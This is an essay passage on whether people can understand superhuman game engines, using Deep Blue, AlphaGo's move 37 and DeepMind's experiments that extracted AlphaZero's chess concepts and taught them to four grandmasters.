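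The grandmaster's conclusion depends heavily on Deep Blue's reliability. Suppose it also offered the rook in 10% of the cases where the offer fails. The chance that an offer works would then be 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10), or about 29%, and the expected score after it would be 0.33. The surprise would be good news again. With these figures, an error rate of about 2% is enough to turn the news from bad to good, because offers that work are rare. The grandmaster could also infer much less from the offer if Deep Blue were already in a lost position, because it would then give up little by offering the rook.

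People new to a strong engine may not yet be confident that it will win. Some commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, as they might have if a weaker player had made it.

### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought Yudkowsky was making too much of an ordinary fact. One pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, and asked whether that made gravity a genius.

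Another reader's answer amounts to the RandomBlue test. In a simplified machine, the ball falls through tubes and goes left or right at each junction. Someone who knows the probabilities at every junction can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without supposing that it is trying to. The ball would still reach the bottom if a random draw with the same probabilities replaced each bounce. A chess player can't predict Kasparov's results this way from the probabilities of his moves, and also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

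A third reader raised the harder case of a thermostat. Someone who sets one to 20 degrees knows what the temperature will be, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat also passes the RandomBlue test. If the heating switched on and off at random, as often as the householder expected, the room would drift away from 20 degrees. So being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps is a sign that something is steering towards that outcome, but not that it is intelligent.

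Deep Blue is hard to predict for a different reason than the thermostat. The householder lacks facts, and a thermometer in the room would make the thermostat's next action obvious. Deep Blue's opponent can see the whole board and know all the rules and still be unable to say what it will play, because they cannot work out where the moves lead.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is closer to the thermostat in this respect. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he is sure they will arrive. The example shows how one can know a result without knowing the steps, but it doesn't involve a smarter mind. The friend only knows the streets better, and Yudkowsky could plan the route himself with a map.

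### Games simple enough to solve

According to Arbital's entry, Vingean uncertainty can fail in a very simple, closed domain. Any careful adult can learn to avoid defeat at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against such a player. The adult might not know which corner it would choose first, but the game would still end in a draw. Wiener separated games like this, in which a player can consider every possibility and prepare for the best reply, from checkers and chess. In chess, people have to judge positions without a complete theory.

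The uncertainty disappears only for people who know the solution. Researchers announced in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play, but their proof relies on a computer search far too large for anyone to remember. A human player therefore still cannot predict a perfect program's moves. Similarly, even a grandmaster may be unable to find the move that a chess endgame tablebase gives in a difficult ending.

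Tic-tac-toe also shows that confidence in the result depends on the position as well as the player. If perfect play leads to a draw, we can only be sure that a perfect player won't lose. With a large enough handicap, we can't be sure even of that. Jeffery Xiong, for example, outscored Leela with a queen against a knight.

### How people learn the goal and the competence

Yudkowsky can predict that he will arrive at the airport only because he knows that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. Predicting that Deep Blue will win likewise requires knowing that it aims to win and is good at winning. People can learn this from its past results or from its design.

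Confidence that a system will win usually comes from its past results. Wiener pointed out that Nelson, the British admiral, took bold risks because he had judged from earlier battles how inexperienced his opponents were at sea. A system's results can also show that it has a goal. The reader who brought up the thermostat argued that when the outcome stays the same while the actions vary, there must be a control system inside, even if nobody can see how it works.

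A longer winning record supports more confidence in the next win. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of another win after n wins and no losses is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins online would give 61/62, or about 98%. But the rule assumes that the next game will be like the earlier ones. KataGo also had an excellent record before Kellin Pelrine beat it repeatedly with the ring attack. Anyone who trusted that record would have taken KataGo's failure to defend its ring as evidence that the ring was safe. The grandmaster made the same inference about Deep Blue's rook offer, and was correct.

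Samuel's program also played unevenly. It played the middle of the game well and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. But after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king stayed in a particular corner. Someone who knew only that the program was a strong player would have wrongly predicted a win there.

The design is a better guide to the goal. Before Deep Blue had played anyone, its programmers could justify believing that it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched through possible moves. But people can misread a design. Samuel's program adjusted its weights to make its first estimate of a position agree with the estimate it reached by looking ahead. It could have made the two agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with winning. Samuel saw this danger and kept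 the count of pieces in the score partly to prevent it.

He also found that a program can rate winning positions highly and still fail to win. If it has two kings against one and has learned that nearly every such position is a win, it rates all its moves equally and may move its pieces aimlessly forever. He solved this by lowering a position's score slightly for each move between it and the win.

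A program's design doesn't reveal how well it will play. In the first seven games of Samuel's first test, the learning copy won three and lost four, and he called the play extremely poor. He had to let it keep playing to discover its later strength. So although people know an engine's goal mainly from its design, they judge its competence mainly by its results.

Arbital's entry imagines explorers finding a giant alien machine with well-made pipes and superconducting cables. They might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent without knowing what the machine was for. This seems right, but the inference relies on the explorers knowing enough engineering to understand part of the design, such as why superconducting cable is a good way to carry electricity. Someone without that knowledge would just see a large, strange object.

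### Whether this is a conception of a smarter agent

A person who is sure that Deep Blue will win but cannot say why its moves are good has only the first of the three grades of grasp, knowing that the agent will win. There is still a good case for calling this a real conception of a superior player, because it changes what people do. A grandmaster who believes that Deep Blue will win will look hard for a trap before taking the rook, and would be glad of a draw. The belief also lets people distinguish Deep Blue from RandomBlue, even though they forecast the same next move for both. If they know the design, they can also predict that reversing the goal would produce a player that tries to lose. Most people's conception of a good surgeon is no richer than this, and nobody says that they cannot conceive of one.

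The objection is that this belief describes the system's superiority only as an expected score. Yudkowsky distinguishes Kasparov from Mr. G only by how often each wins. A machine that looked up its moves in an impossibly large table would also fit this belief, since a surprising move from it would be just as alarming as one from Deep Blue. People who know how Deep Blue searches can rule out the table, but they still don't know what advantage its search found in a particular move.

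I think the case against is stronger for intelligence. People who know that Deep Blue will win have a positive conception of a better player. It goes beyond "something that beats us", because they know what Deep Blue is aiming at and how to interpret its surprising moves. But they can know all this without having any idea what makes its play better. If two grandmasters both declined the rook, one because Deep Blue offered it and the other after seeing that taking it led to checkmate eight moves later, only the second would have worked out any of what Deep Blue calculated.

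## AlphaGo's unexpected moves and what experts made of them

The usual example of a move no human would have thought of is AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. Go professionals have had ten years to study it, so if experts can understand a stronger player's moves after seeing them, they should be able to understand this one.

### A stone on the fifth line

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and they win mainly by surrounding more empty points than the opponent. Points near the edge take fewer stones to surround, because the edge forms one side of the boundary. A stone on the third line from the edge is well placed to secure points along it, while one on the fourth gives up some of that security for more influence over the centre.

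In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone, one line further from the edge. The opponent usually pushes along underneath and gains points at the edge, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Against a stone on the third line this is a normal trade, since each stone the opponent adds has only two empty points between it and the edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, made its shoulder hit against a White stone on the fourth line, where each added stone has three. Go teachers had long considered that too many points to give up for influence in the centre, where points are hard to surround.

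Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan (the highest rank) professional, was commentating in English. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he assumed that someone had entered the move wrongly. One commentator double-checked his screens and said "I think we're seeing an original move", according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Over the next few minutes, commentators first suspected a slip, then admitted that they did not understand the move, and then said that such moves were known to be bad. Approval came later. On the day of the game, Shenoute passed on a rumour in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that one of AlphaGo's moves, possibly this one, had made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh.

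Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, also thought the move odd at first, but he changed his mind and told Wired's Cade Metz that it was not a human move and that it was beautiful. Quartz's *It's not a human move*, whose title quotes him, reported that some people had taken the move for a glitch.

Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee needed more than 12 minutes to reply. That was about a tenth of the two hours each player had before overtime. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded.

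The experts had trouble with more than one move. American Go E-Journal reported that Hassabis described AlphaGo as confident of winning from the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Shenoute heard a 9-dan commentator say, around move 150, that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps not starting a fight at the top of the board, but Lee still lost. The Future of Life Institute reported that when a reporter asked Lee about AlphaGo's weaknesses, he said he supposed he had lost because he couldn't find any.

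### What "one in ten thousand" measures

AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, according to Metz's report in Wired. Google DeepMind gives the same figure as the move's chance "of being used", without saying by whom. David Silver, who led the project, explained that the program used such estimates to decide which moves to examine. Dean traces the number to the policy network trained to imitate strong players on an online Go server.

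So the figure is a prediction about people, not a measure of how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. Those people were the server's strong players, not necessarily professionals with two hours to think. The network's published accuracy of 57% is for its first choice of move, so it is weak evidence of how well the network estimates the chances of very unlikely moves.

The 1-in-10,000 figure is also less impressive than it sounds. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and the network gives most of them very low probabilities because they are bad. Suppose that 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Together they have a 2% chance, so a human who makes 100 moves in a game should play about two of them. A real network would rate many of the 200 lower, which would reduce the total, but unlikely moves as a group would still be fairly common. A beginner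 who placed stones at random would play them constantly. In the Google Arts & Culture exhibit, Hassabis similarly says that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing randomly, but that a creative move must also be effective.

The low estimate made the move harder for AlphaGo to find. The search's bonus for an unexplored move grows only with the square root of the number of simulations, so a move rated at 1 in 10,000 needs 10,000 times as many simulations to get the same bonus as a move rated at 1 in 100. The search delays such moves for a long time but doesn't exclude them. Once the search tried the shoulder hit, the resulting positions must have scored well enough for it to keep returning to that move.

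### The move under stronger engines

KataGo's main developer, an expert amateur player, has looked at move 37 with a recent version of the engine. Before any search, KataGo's policy network gives the move, a shoulder hit, a probability of about 25%, which makes it one of the obvious candidates. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. The two figures are compatible because AlphaGo's network predicted human players' moves, while KataGo's has learned from self-play to predict what its own search will choose.

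The move does not seem to depend on very deep calculation. The developer says that there is no tactical problem around it to solve and that the likely sequences are plain enough. The hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will turn out well over the next 50 or 100 moves, and engines are furthest ahead of people in this kind of judgement. Top professionals can still occasionally outcalculate them in long, sharp fights, where the outcome depends on one exact sequence. Lee's first idea of AlphaGo as a calculating machine was therefore nearly the reverse of its actual strengths.

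Analysis by stronger engines broadly supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other move first, waited for the reply, and then played the same shoulder hit. But the article also says that both players had other moves about as good, Lee's reply was fine, and the evaluation hardly changed over the next few moves.

If an engine evaluated every position perfectly, a player's own move could only keep the evaluation steady or lower it, because the evaluation would already account for the best move. The flat evaluation therefore shows that move 37 was not a mistake. However, AlphaGo could have played something else and kept the same chances, which weakens the case for the move's fame.

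This is hard to reconcile with the usual account. Hassabis called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game, and The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) says it is widely considered to have secured the victory. The move may instead have helped by unsettling Lee and making him use up time. But a bad move can also unsettle an opponent. Kasparov reportedly lost confidence in 1997 over a move that Deep Blue had picked at random because of a bug.

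The developer also doubts that move 37 differs in kind from surprising moves by human experts. Top professionals sometimes intuitively play moves that most strong amateurs would never consider, and on this view AlphaGo was further along the same scale. Fan disagrees. He told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played the move, and he credited it to AlphaGo's freedom from the tradition of human play. His explanation only loosely fits the version that played Lee, because the network that proposed its moves had learned from human games, but it fits AlphaGo Zero much better.

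### Lee Sedol's move 78

Three days later, Lee had lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when he played a move whose probability DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000. Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's. AlphaGo replied badly on move 79, and its position collapsed. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reported that Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant".

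Strong amateurs began to question Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 within hours. apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked whether it would have worked if AlphaGo had replied one point to the side. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same forum thread, at first suspected a trick, then decided that the wedge was Lee's best move, but still thought the other reply would have left Lee worse off. A professional who had been watching said he had not seen that reply during the game. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that an improved AlphaGo kept its advantage after the wedge.

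AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, though a human surprised by Lee's wedge would normally have stopped to think. One contributor to the thread suggested that AlphaGo's search had barely explored the wedge before Lee played it, because the policy network rated it so low. Another doubted that a longer think would have helped, since Hassabis had said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances did not drop until about move 87. Either way, AlphaGo's reliance on predictions of human moves probably hurt it here.

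| | AlphaGo's move 37 | Lee's move 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that a human would play it | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Later view of the move | Sound, with other moves about as good | Lee's best try, but probably answerable |
| Opponent's reply | Sound | A serious mistake |
| Effect on the game | Little change in the evaluation | Turned a losing game into a win |

As with Deep Blue's rook offer, a surprising move is a sign of strength only if the player's surprising moves usually succeed. Move 78 was the better example of a very unlikely move that worked, yet Lee Sedol, who played it, lost the match 4–1. AlphaGo's later results suggest that its surprising moves usually succeeded.

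### "Alien" play and familiar play

Experts disagreed about whether AlphaGo's play looked human. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reported that after the first game, the Korean commentator Kim Sung-ryong said AlphaGo had played like a human professional without the emotion. Fan made his "not a human move" remark the next day, about the same version of the program. In July he told the European Go Congress that AlphaGo was "a new Lee Changho", according to American Go E-Journal's *Fan Hui 2P* (2016). Lee Changho is a Korean champion famous for calm play and narrow wins.

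AlphaZero's chess divided people in the same way. When DeepMind published its first games in December 2017, Hassabis said it played in an almost alien way, unlike either a human or a program. The Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen said he had always wondered what it would be like if a superior species landed on Earth and showed people how it played chess, and now he knew. Kasparov, however, was pleased that its style was dynamic, much like his own. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who wrote a book about AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, compared them to the lost notebooks of a great player of the past.

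Sadler and Regan describe habits of AlphaZero's that any club player can recognise, such as pushing a rook's pawn towards the enemy king, or sacrificing material to leave the opponent's pieces with no useful moves. Human masters had done both, but AlphaZero did them more often and for less immediate gain. "Alien" fairly describes how this felt to someone who had spent years with conventional engines, but the impression came more from what they were used to than from the play being beyond human understanding. Players tend to stop using the word once they know what a move is for.

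At the match's tenth anniversary in 2026, Hassabis told an audience in Seoul that move 37 was the most incredible moment of the match and showed that AI can be creative. Lee talked more about what players had learned since. He said the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's top player, was like heaven and earth, and that Go had shown that people improve quickly the more they understand and study AI, according to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), an article in a Korean financial newspaper.

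서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reports on a lecture Lee had given that July, in which he said that AI had widened the gap between professionals because the best players make better use of it. Anyone can look up an engine's preferred move for free, so if seeing the move were enough to understand it, weaker professionals should have been catching up. The best players may just study harder, but Lee's observation at least fits the idea that a player needs considerable skill to learn much from a stronger player's moves.

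### Explaining a move after the fact

In the months after the match, Fan reviewed all five games with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two top Chinese professionals. They also had the assessments AlphaGo made during play. Their commentary on the fifth game is some of the best evidence of what experts could and couldn't follow.

White's 40th move in that game was a jump towards the centre. Fan, in *Challenge Match*, writes that the move "had surpassed our imagination", but that everyone agreed it was right once they had seen it. He explains that the jump loosely connected White's unrelated groups on the left and right, limited what Black could build at the top, and began to enclose the centre. A reader can check each of these claims on the board, and a player who understood them could look for a similar jump in another game.

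Fan also reports an argument by Nie Weiping, a Chinese master, about the opening of the same game. Black seemed to have claimed a lot of territory. Nie imagined removing four White stones and four Black stones that roughly cancelled out. Black's remaining stones were cramped, and too many of them served the same purpose, so he concluded that AlphaGo had been right to prefer White. Professionals used this method long before AlphaGo. Nie was looking for support for AlphaGo's judgment, but the method could have led him to favor Black instead.

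Fan's treatment of move 58 is less convincing. AlphaGo made an exchange that looked like a blunder, after which a group of its own stones died. Fan checked the data and found that the program's estimated chance of winning had barely moved. He calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, allows that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game, and suggests that a move the dead stones later made possible at the bottom compensated for their loss. This may all be true, but Fan concluded from AlphaGo's estimate that the exchange was no disaster before he had a reason why, and the same kind of estimate had stayed high for several moves after the mistake in game four.

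Professionals now defer to engines much more readily than they did in 2016. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on Shin's handicap match against KataGo, remarks that when the engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. That is sensible, since an odd move from a stronger player usually means trouble for the opponent. It is also the attitude of someone who knows that the engine will win but doesn't understand how. Many amateurs have given up opening sequences because engines rate them poorly, though they could not say what is wrong with them.

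A player who learns the reason for a move afterwards can still count as understanding it if they can use the idea in new positions. Researchers could test this for move 37 by asking professionals to judge fifth-line shoulder hits in a set of positions, some where the move is good and some where it loses points. Players who understood move 37 should sort the positions better than players who had only heard that it was brilliant. Nobody seems to have tried this, although researchers have run a related experiment on chess grandmasters with ideas from AlphaZero.

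There is some evidence that people learned from AlphaGo. Fan said that playing it had made him better and shown him things he had not seen before, and his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 by the time of the Lee match, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. One player's ranking is weak evidence, and months of practice against any strong opponent might have raised it as much.

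The live commentary on move 37 began below the first of the three grades of grasp, since several experts thought AlphaGo had made a mistake. Later commentary reaches the second grade for some moves, such as the jump in game five, but only partly reaches it for move 37. Professionals can explain what that move, a shoulder hit, does, but not why its effect is worth the points it gives White at the edge.

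KataGo's developer suspects that nobody can usefully put the reason into words, because it comes down to an overall preference for some positions over others. Professionals who have trained with engines for years may now share that preference, learned more from practice and correction than from argument. If so, the three grades need not come in order. A professional today might find a move like the 37th in their own game and be no better able to explain it than Redmond was.

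## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Fan Hui and the professionals who reviewed the games with him had to infer the reasons for AlphaGo's moves from the moves themselves and its estimated chances of winning. A more direct approach is to look for concepts inside an engine's network, teach them to people and test whether those people can use them in new positions. Researchers at DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero and four of the world's best chess players.

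### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its network might have contained nothing that a chess player would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network for more than a hundred human concepts. They wrote each concept as a rule that gives every position a number. The rule for the bishop pair, for example, gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other rules came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, which scored features such as king safety.

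For each concept, the researchers ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activity in one layer. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of that activity that predicts the concept's value in each position, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. If the probe predicts well, the layer holds the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. Probes fitted to the raw board position or to an untrained network usually did much worse, so training must have made the information easier to extract.

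McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts, at least in part, in AlphaZero's network. Most became detectable quite suddenly, after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also tried to predict the network's value estimate using only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. As training went on, the weights given to the pieces in this prediction settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

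Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He found that the version from step 16,000 valued the pieces inaccurately, and it lost all 100 of its games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king. The analysis of the value estimate also showed that AlphaZero learned about material first and king safety later.

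A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Still, AlphaZero was never rewarded for resembling people, so the overlap between its concepts and human ones suggests that some human concepts are useful to any strong player, not just habits of human thought.

AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and narrowed its choice as it trained. Recorded human play instead started with an overwhelming preference for pushing the king's pawn two squares and later widened to more openings.

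Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, many people now regard two of Black's replies as equally good. Two of AlphaZero's four runs gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and the other two gave the other reply at least 88%. Some of AlphaZero's strong preferences therefore arise by chance in training, and a human player can't learn anything from them.

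McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to find recurring patterns of activity in the network, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers using human concepts. Those patterns might be ideas that people lack, or just part of how the network chooses a move.

### Testing the concepts in Chess960

A network might also have learned to recognise familiar arrangements of pieces without learning the general idea behind them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this using Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Memorised openings are useless in Chess960, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

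The researchers studied a transformer that plays without search, rather than AlphaZero. It plays at about grandmaster level in ordinary chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960. They fitted probes for six concepts on positions from ordinary chess, then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10–20%, and they conclude that the engine relies on memorised patterns. Their table shows smaller losses, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Their best method still recognised each concept in 71–77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the loss may also come from the probes, which were trained only on ordinary positions and could have learned to rely on features that are common there. The engine still seems to represent the concepts after the change, but more weakly.

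Accuracy also fell across the layers, from 80–85% for the clearest concepts in the early layers to 50–65% in the late ones. Lomasov and colleagues call the late layers "alien", which may be too strong, because the last layers only need to produce a move, and a network can drop information about the centre once it has used it. But the result fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that human concepts explain the later layers poorly.

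### Extracting a concept that has no name

A probe can find only concepts somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented each one as a concept vector, a direction in the network's activity.

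The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which the fully trained program and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. AlphaZero must have learned the right move in such a position late in its training, when it was already very strong, so the idea behind the move was unlikely to be basic.

In each position, they ran the tree search and took the line of play that AlphaZero liked best, along with a line that it had considered and rated clearly lower. They assumed that some concept explained the preference. If so, there should be a set of weights, v, that gives the better line a higher score at every step. They looked for the smallest weights that do this:

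minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity at step t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so the calculation must also require some minimum gap between the two scores.

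Suppose that a layer contained only three numbers and that the required gap was 0.3.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Worse line, step 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chosen line, step 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Worse line, step 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The first number is 0.6 higher in the chosen line at both steps, so a weight of 0.5 on it produces the gap of 0.3. The other two numbers do not separate the lines consistently, so their weights are zero and the concept vector is (0.5, 0, 0).

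Each layer that Schut and colleagues used contains 16,384 numbers, so many vectors could separate two lines of play by chance. To make this less likely, the researchers required the vector to separate the chosen line from additional worse lines that branch off at later moves. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

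This procedure produces many vectors. Some represent ideas every good player knows, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts they could teach to a weaker network.

For each concept, the researchers collected other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's choice from a worse line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. In the examples they describe, brief training on one concept brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. This teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

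Next, the researchers tried to remove concepts that people already had. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main directions of activity for each set. They then rebuilt each concept vector twice, once from the human directions and once from AlphaZero's, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of every 10,000 concepts, about 240 would survive the first filter and 175 the second.

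Passing the second filter is weak evidence that a concept is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions had an advantage in reconstructing them. Human games are also an incomplete record of what humans know, since grandmasters may understand many ideas that rarely come up in their games. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly a matter of judgement, because any complex idea will be related to some familiar one.

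### One of the puzzles

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, each consisting of a position and AlphaZero's move. In one, White has to choose where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster given this puzzle put it on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

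White ends up with the position the grandmaster wanted, and it is Black's turn in both cases, but Black has had a free pawn move. A free move usually helps, but this one hurts Black because the pawn on h6 leaves the king more exposed.

In one line that AlphaZero examined, White later gives up the queen for only a bishop and a knight. White then brings out more pieces rather than attacking immediately, and stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

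After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and gave two reasons for it. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's plan to advance another pawn, and it gives White's pawns a target. Both reasons are correct but ordinary, and neither involves the queen sacrifice. Provoking a pawn move like this is also an old human idea. If the puzzle contains anything new, it is how AlphaZero uses the weakness.

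A second puzzle for the same concept looks very different. White makes a quiet queen move and prepares to push a pawn that shelters White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, usually by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit a large share of good chess moves. They admit that it is not immediately clear what the two examples have in common, and that their description may miss much of the idea.

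The researchers also compared the new vectors with vectors for human concepts to see which concepts tend to appear in the same positions. This concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the full map contained 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept does little to narrow down a new concept's meaning.

### How the grandmasters did

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the paper, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players worked at home and had two hours to solve a first set of puzzles, one hour to study AlphaZero's analysis of them, and two hours to solve a second set based on the same concepts. Each player had three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each set, and nobody told them which puzzles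 shared a concept. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two sets at random.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They also asked for written reasoning and marked a matching move wrong if the reasoning was wrong, which makes lucky guesses less of a problem.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
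| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

Two of the published figures look wrong. The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, but going from 6 of 16 puzzles to 7 of 15 is a gain of about 9. The paper's earlier version gives this player's scores as 38% and 44%, which fit 16 puzzles in both sets. The published 6-point gain may be left over from that earlier count.

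Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, since the players solved 11 more puzzles across 13 concepts, but the standard error is too small for these results. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Given the total gain of 11, the changes vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. Even then, the standard deviation is 1.14, and dividing by √13 gives a standard error of 0.32. Unless the 0.12 measures something other than the variation between concepts, the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

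The improvement is still unlikely to be chance. Even with the larger standard error, the average gain could be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives weaker evidence. Eight of the ten concepts that changed improved, and if improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight would improve about 5% of the time.

### What the players may have learned

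The experiment with the grandmasters had no control group. The researchers did use a control when they taught the student network, comparing it with a network that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. A grandmaster who had spent the hour on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles might have improved just as much.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first set may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves, but reply that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. However, the puzzles came from positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero picks the wrong move, so the obvious move was likely to be wrong more often than in an ordinary game. A grandmaster who had just seen the answers to 12 puzzles, after getting all 12 wrong, could easily have worked this out. Distrusting their first choice would then have raised their score even if they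 had learned no new concept.

The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general preferences. In one puzzle, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop to attack the enemy king, which leads only to a draw. AlphaZero kept its advantage by pushing a pawn one square to support the centre. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional". Someone who has seen several examples like this may start to prefer quiet moves everywhere. This would weaken the claim that the players learned 8 particular concepts. It matters less to the question of whether people can understand the engine, because a feel for what AlphaZero tends to prefer is also knowledge about AlphaZero.

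The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* on Lichess suggests another reason to doubt that the players lacked the concepts. People often notice a familiar idea in the position but reject the move because they have missed something later in the line. In the bishop puzzle, for example, the idea is familiar and the hard part is seeing that the queen sacrifice works. On this view, AlphaZero had no concept that the grandmaster lacked and only calculated better. But better calculation alone would not explain why the players improved after an hour of study, so they must have learned at least which moves were worth calculating.

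Agreement with AlphaZero is an imperfect measure of good chess. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also drew without any risk and would have given a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero assumes an opponent as strong as itself, so its choice of move doesn't account for human mistakes. The grandmaster was probably right about how to play against a person, and marking that answer wrong would penalize the player for knowing something AlphaZero doesn't take into account.

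The scores can also understate what players learned. The researchers noticed that players in the second set often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They suspect that the players had learned the idea but trusted their old habits more.

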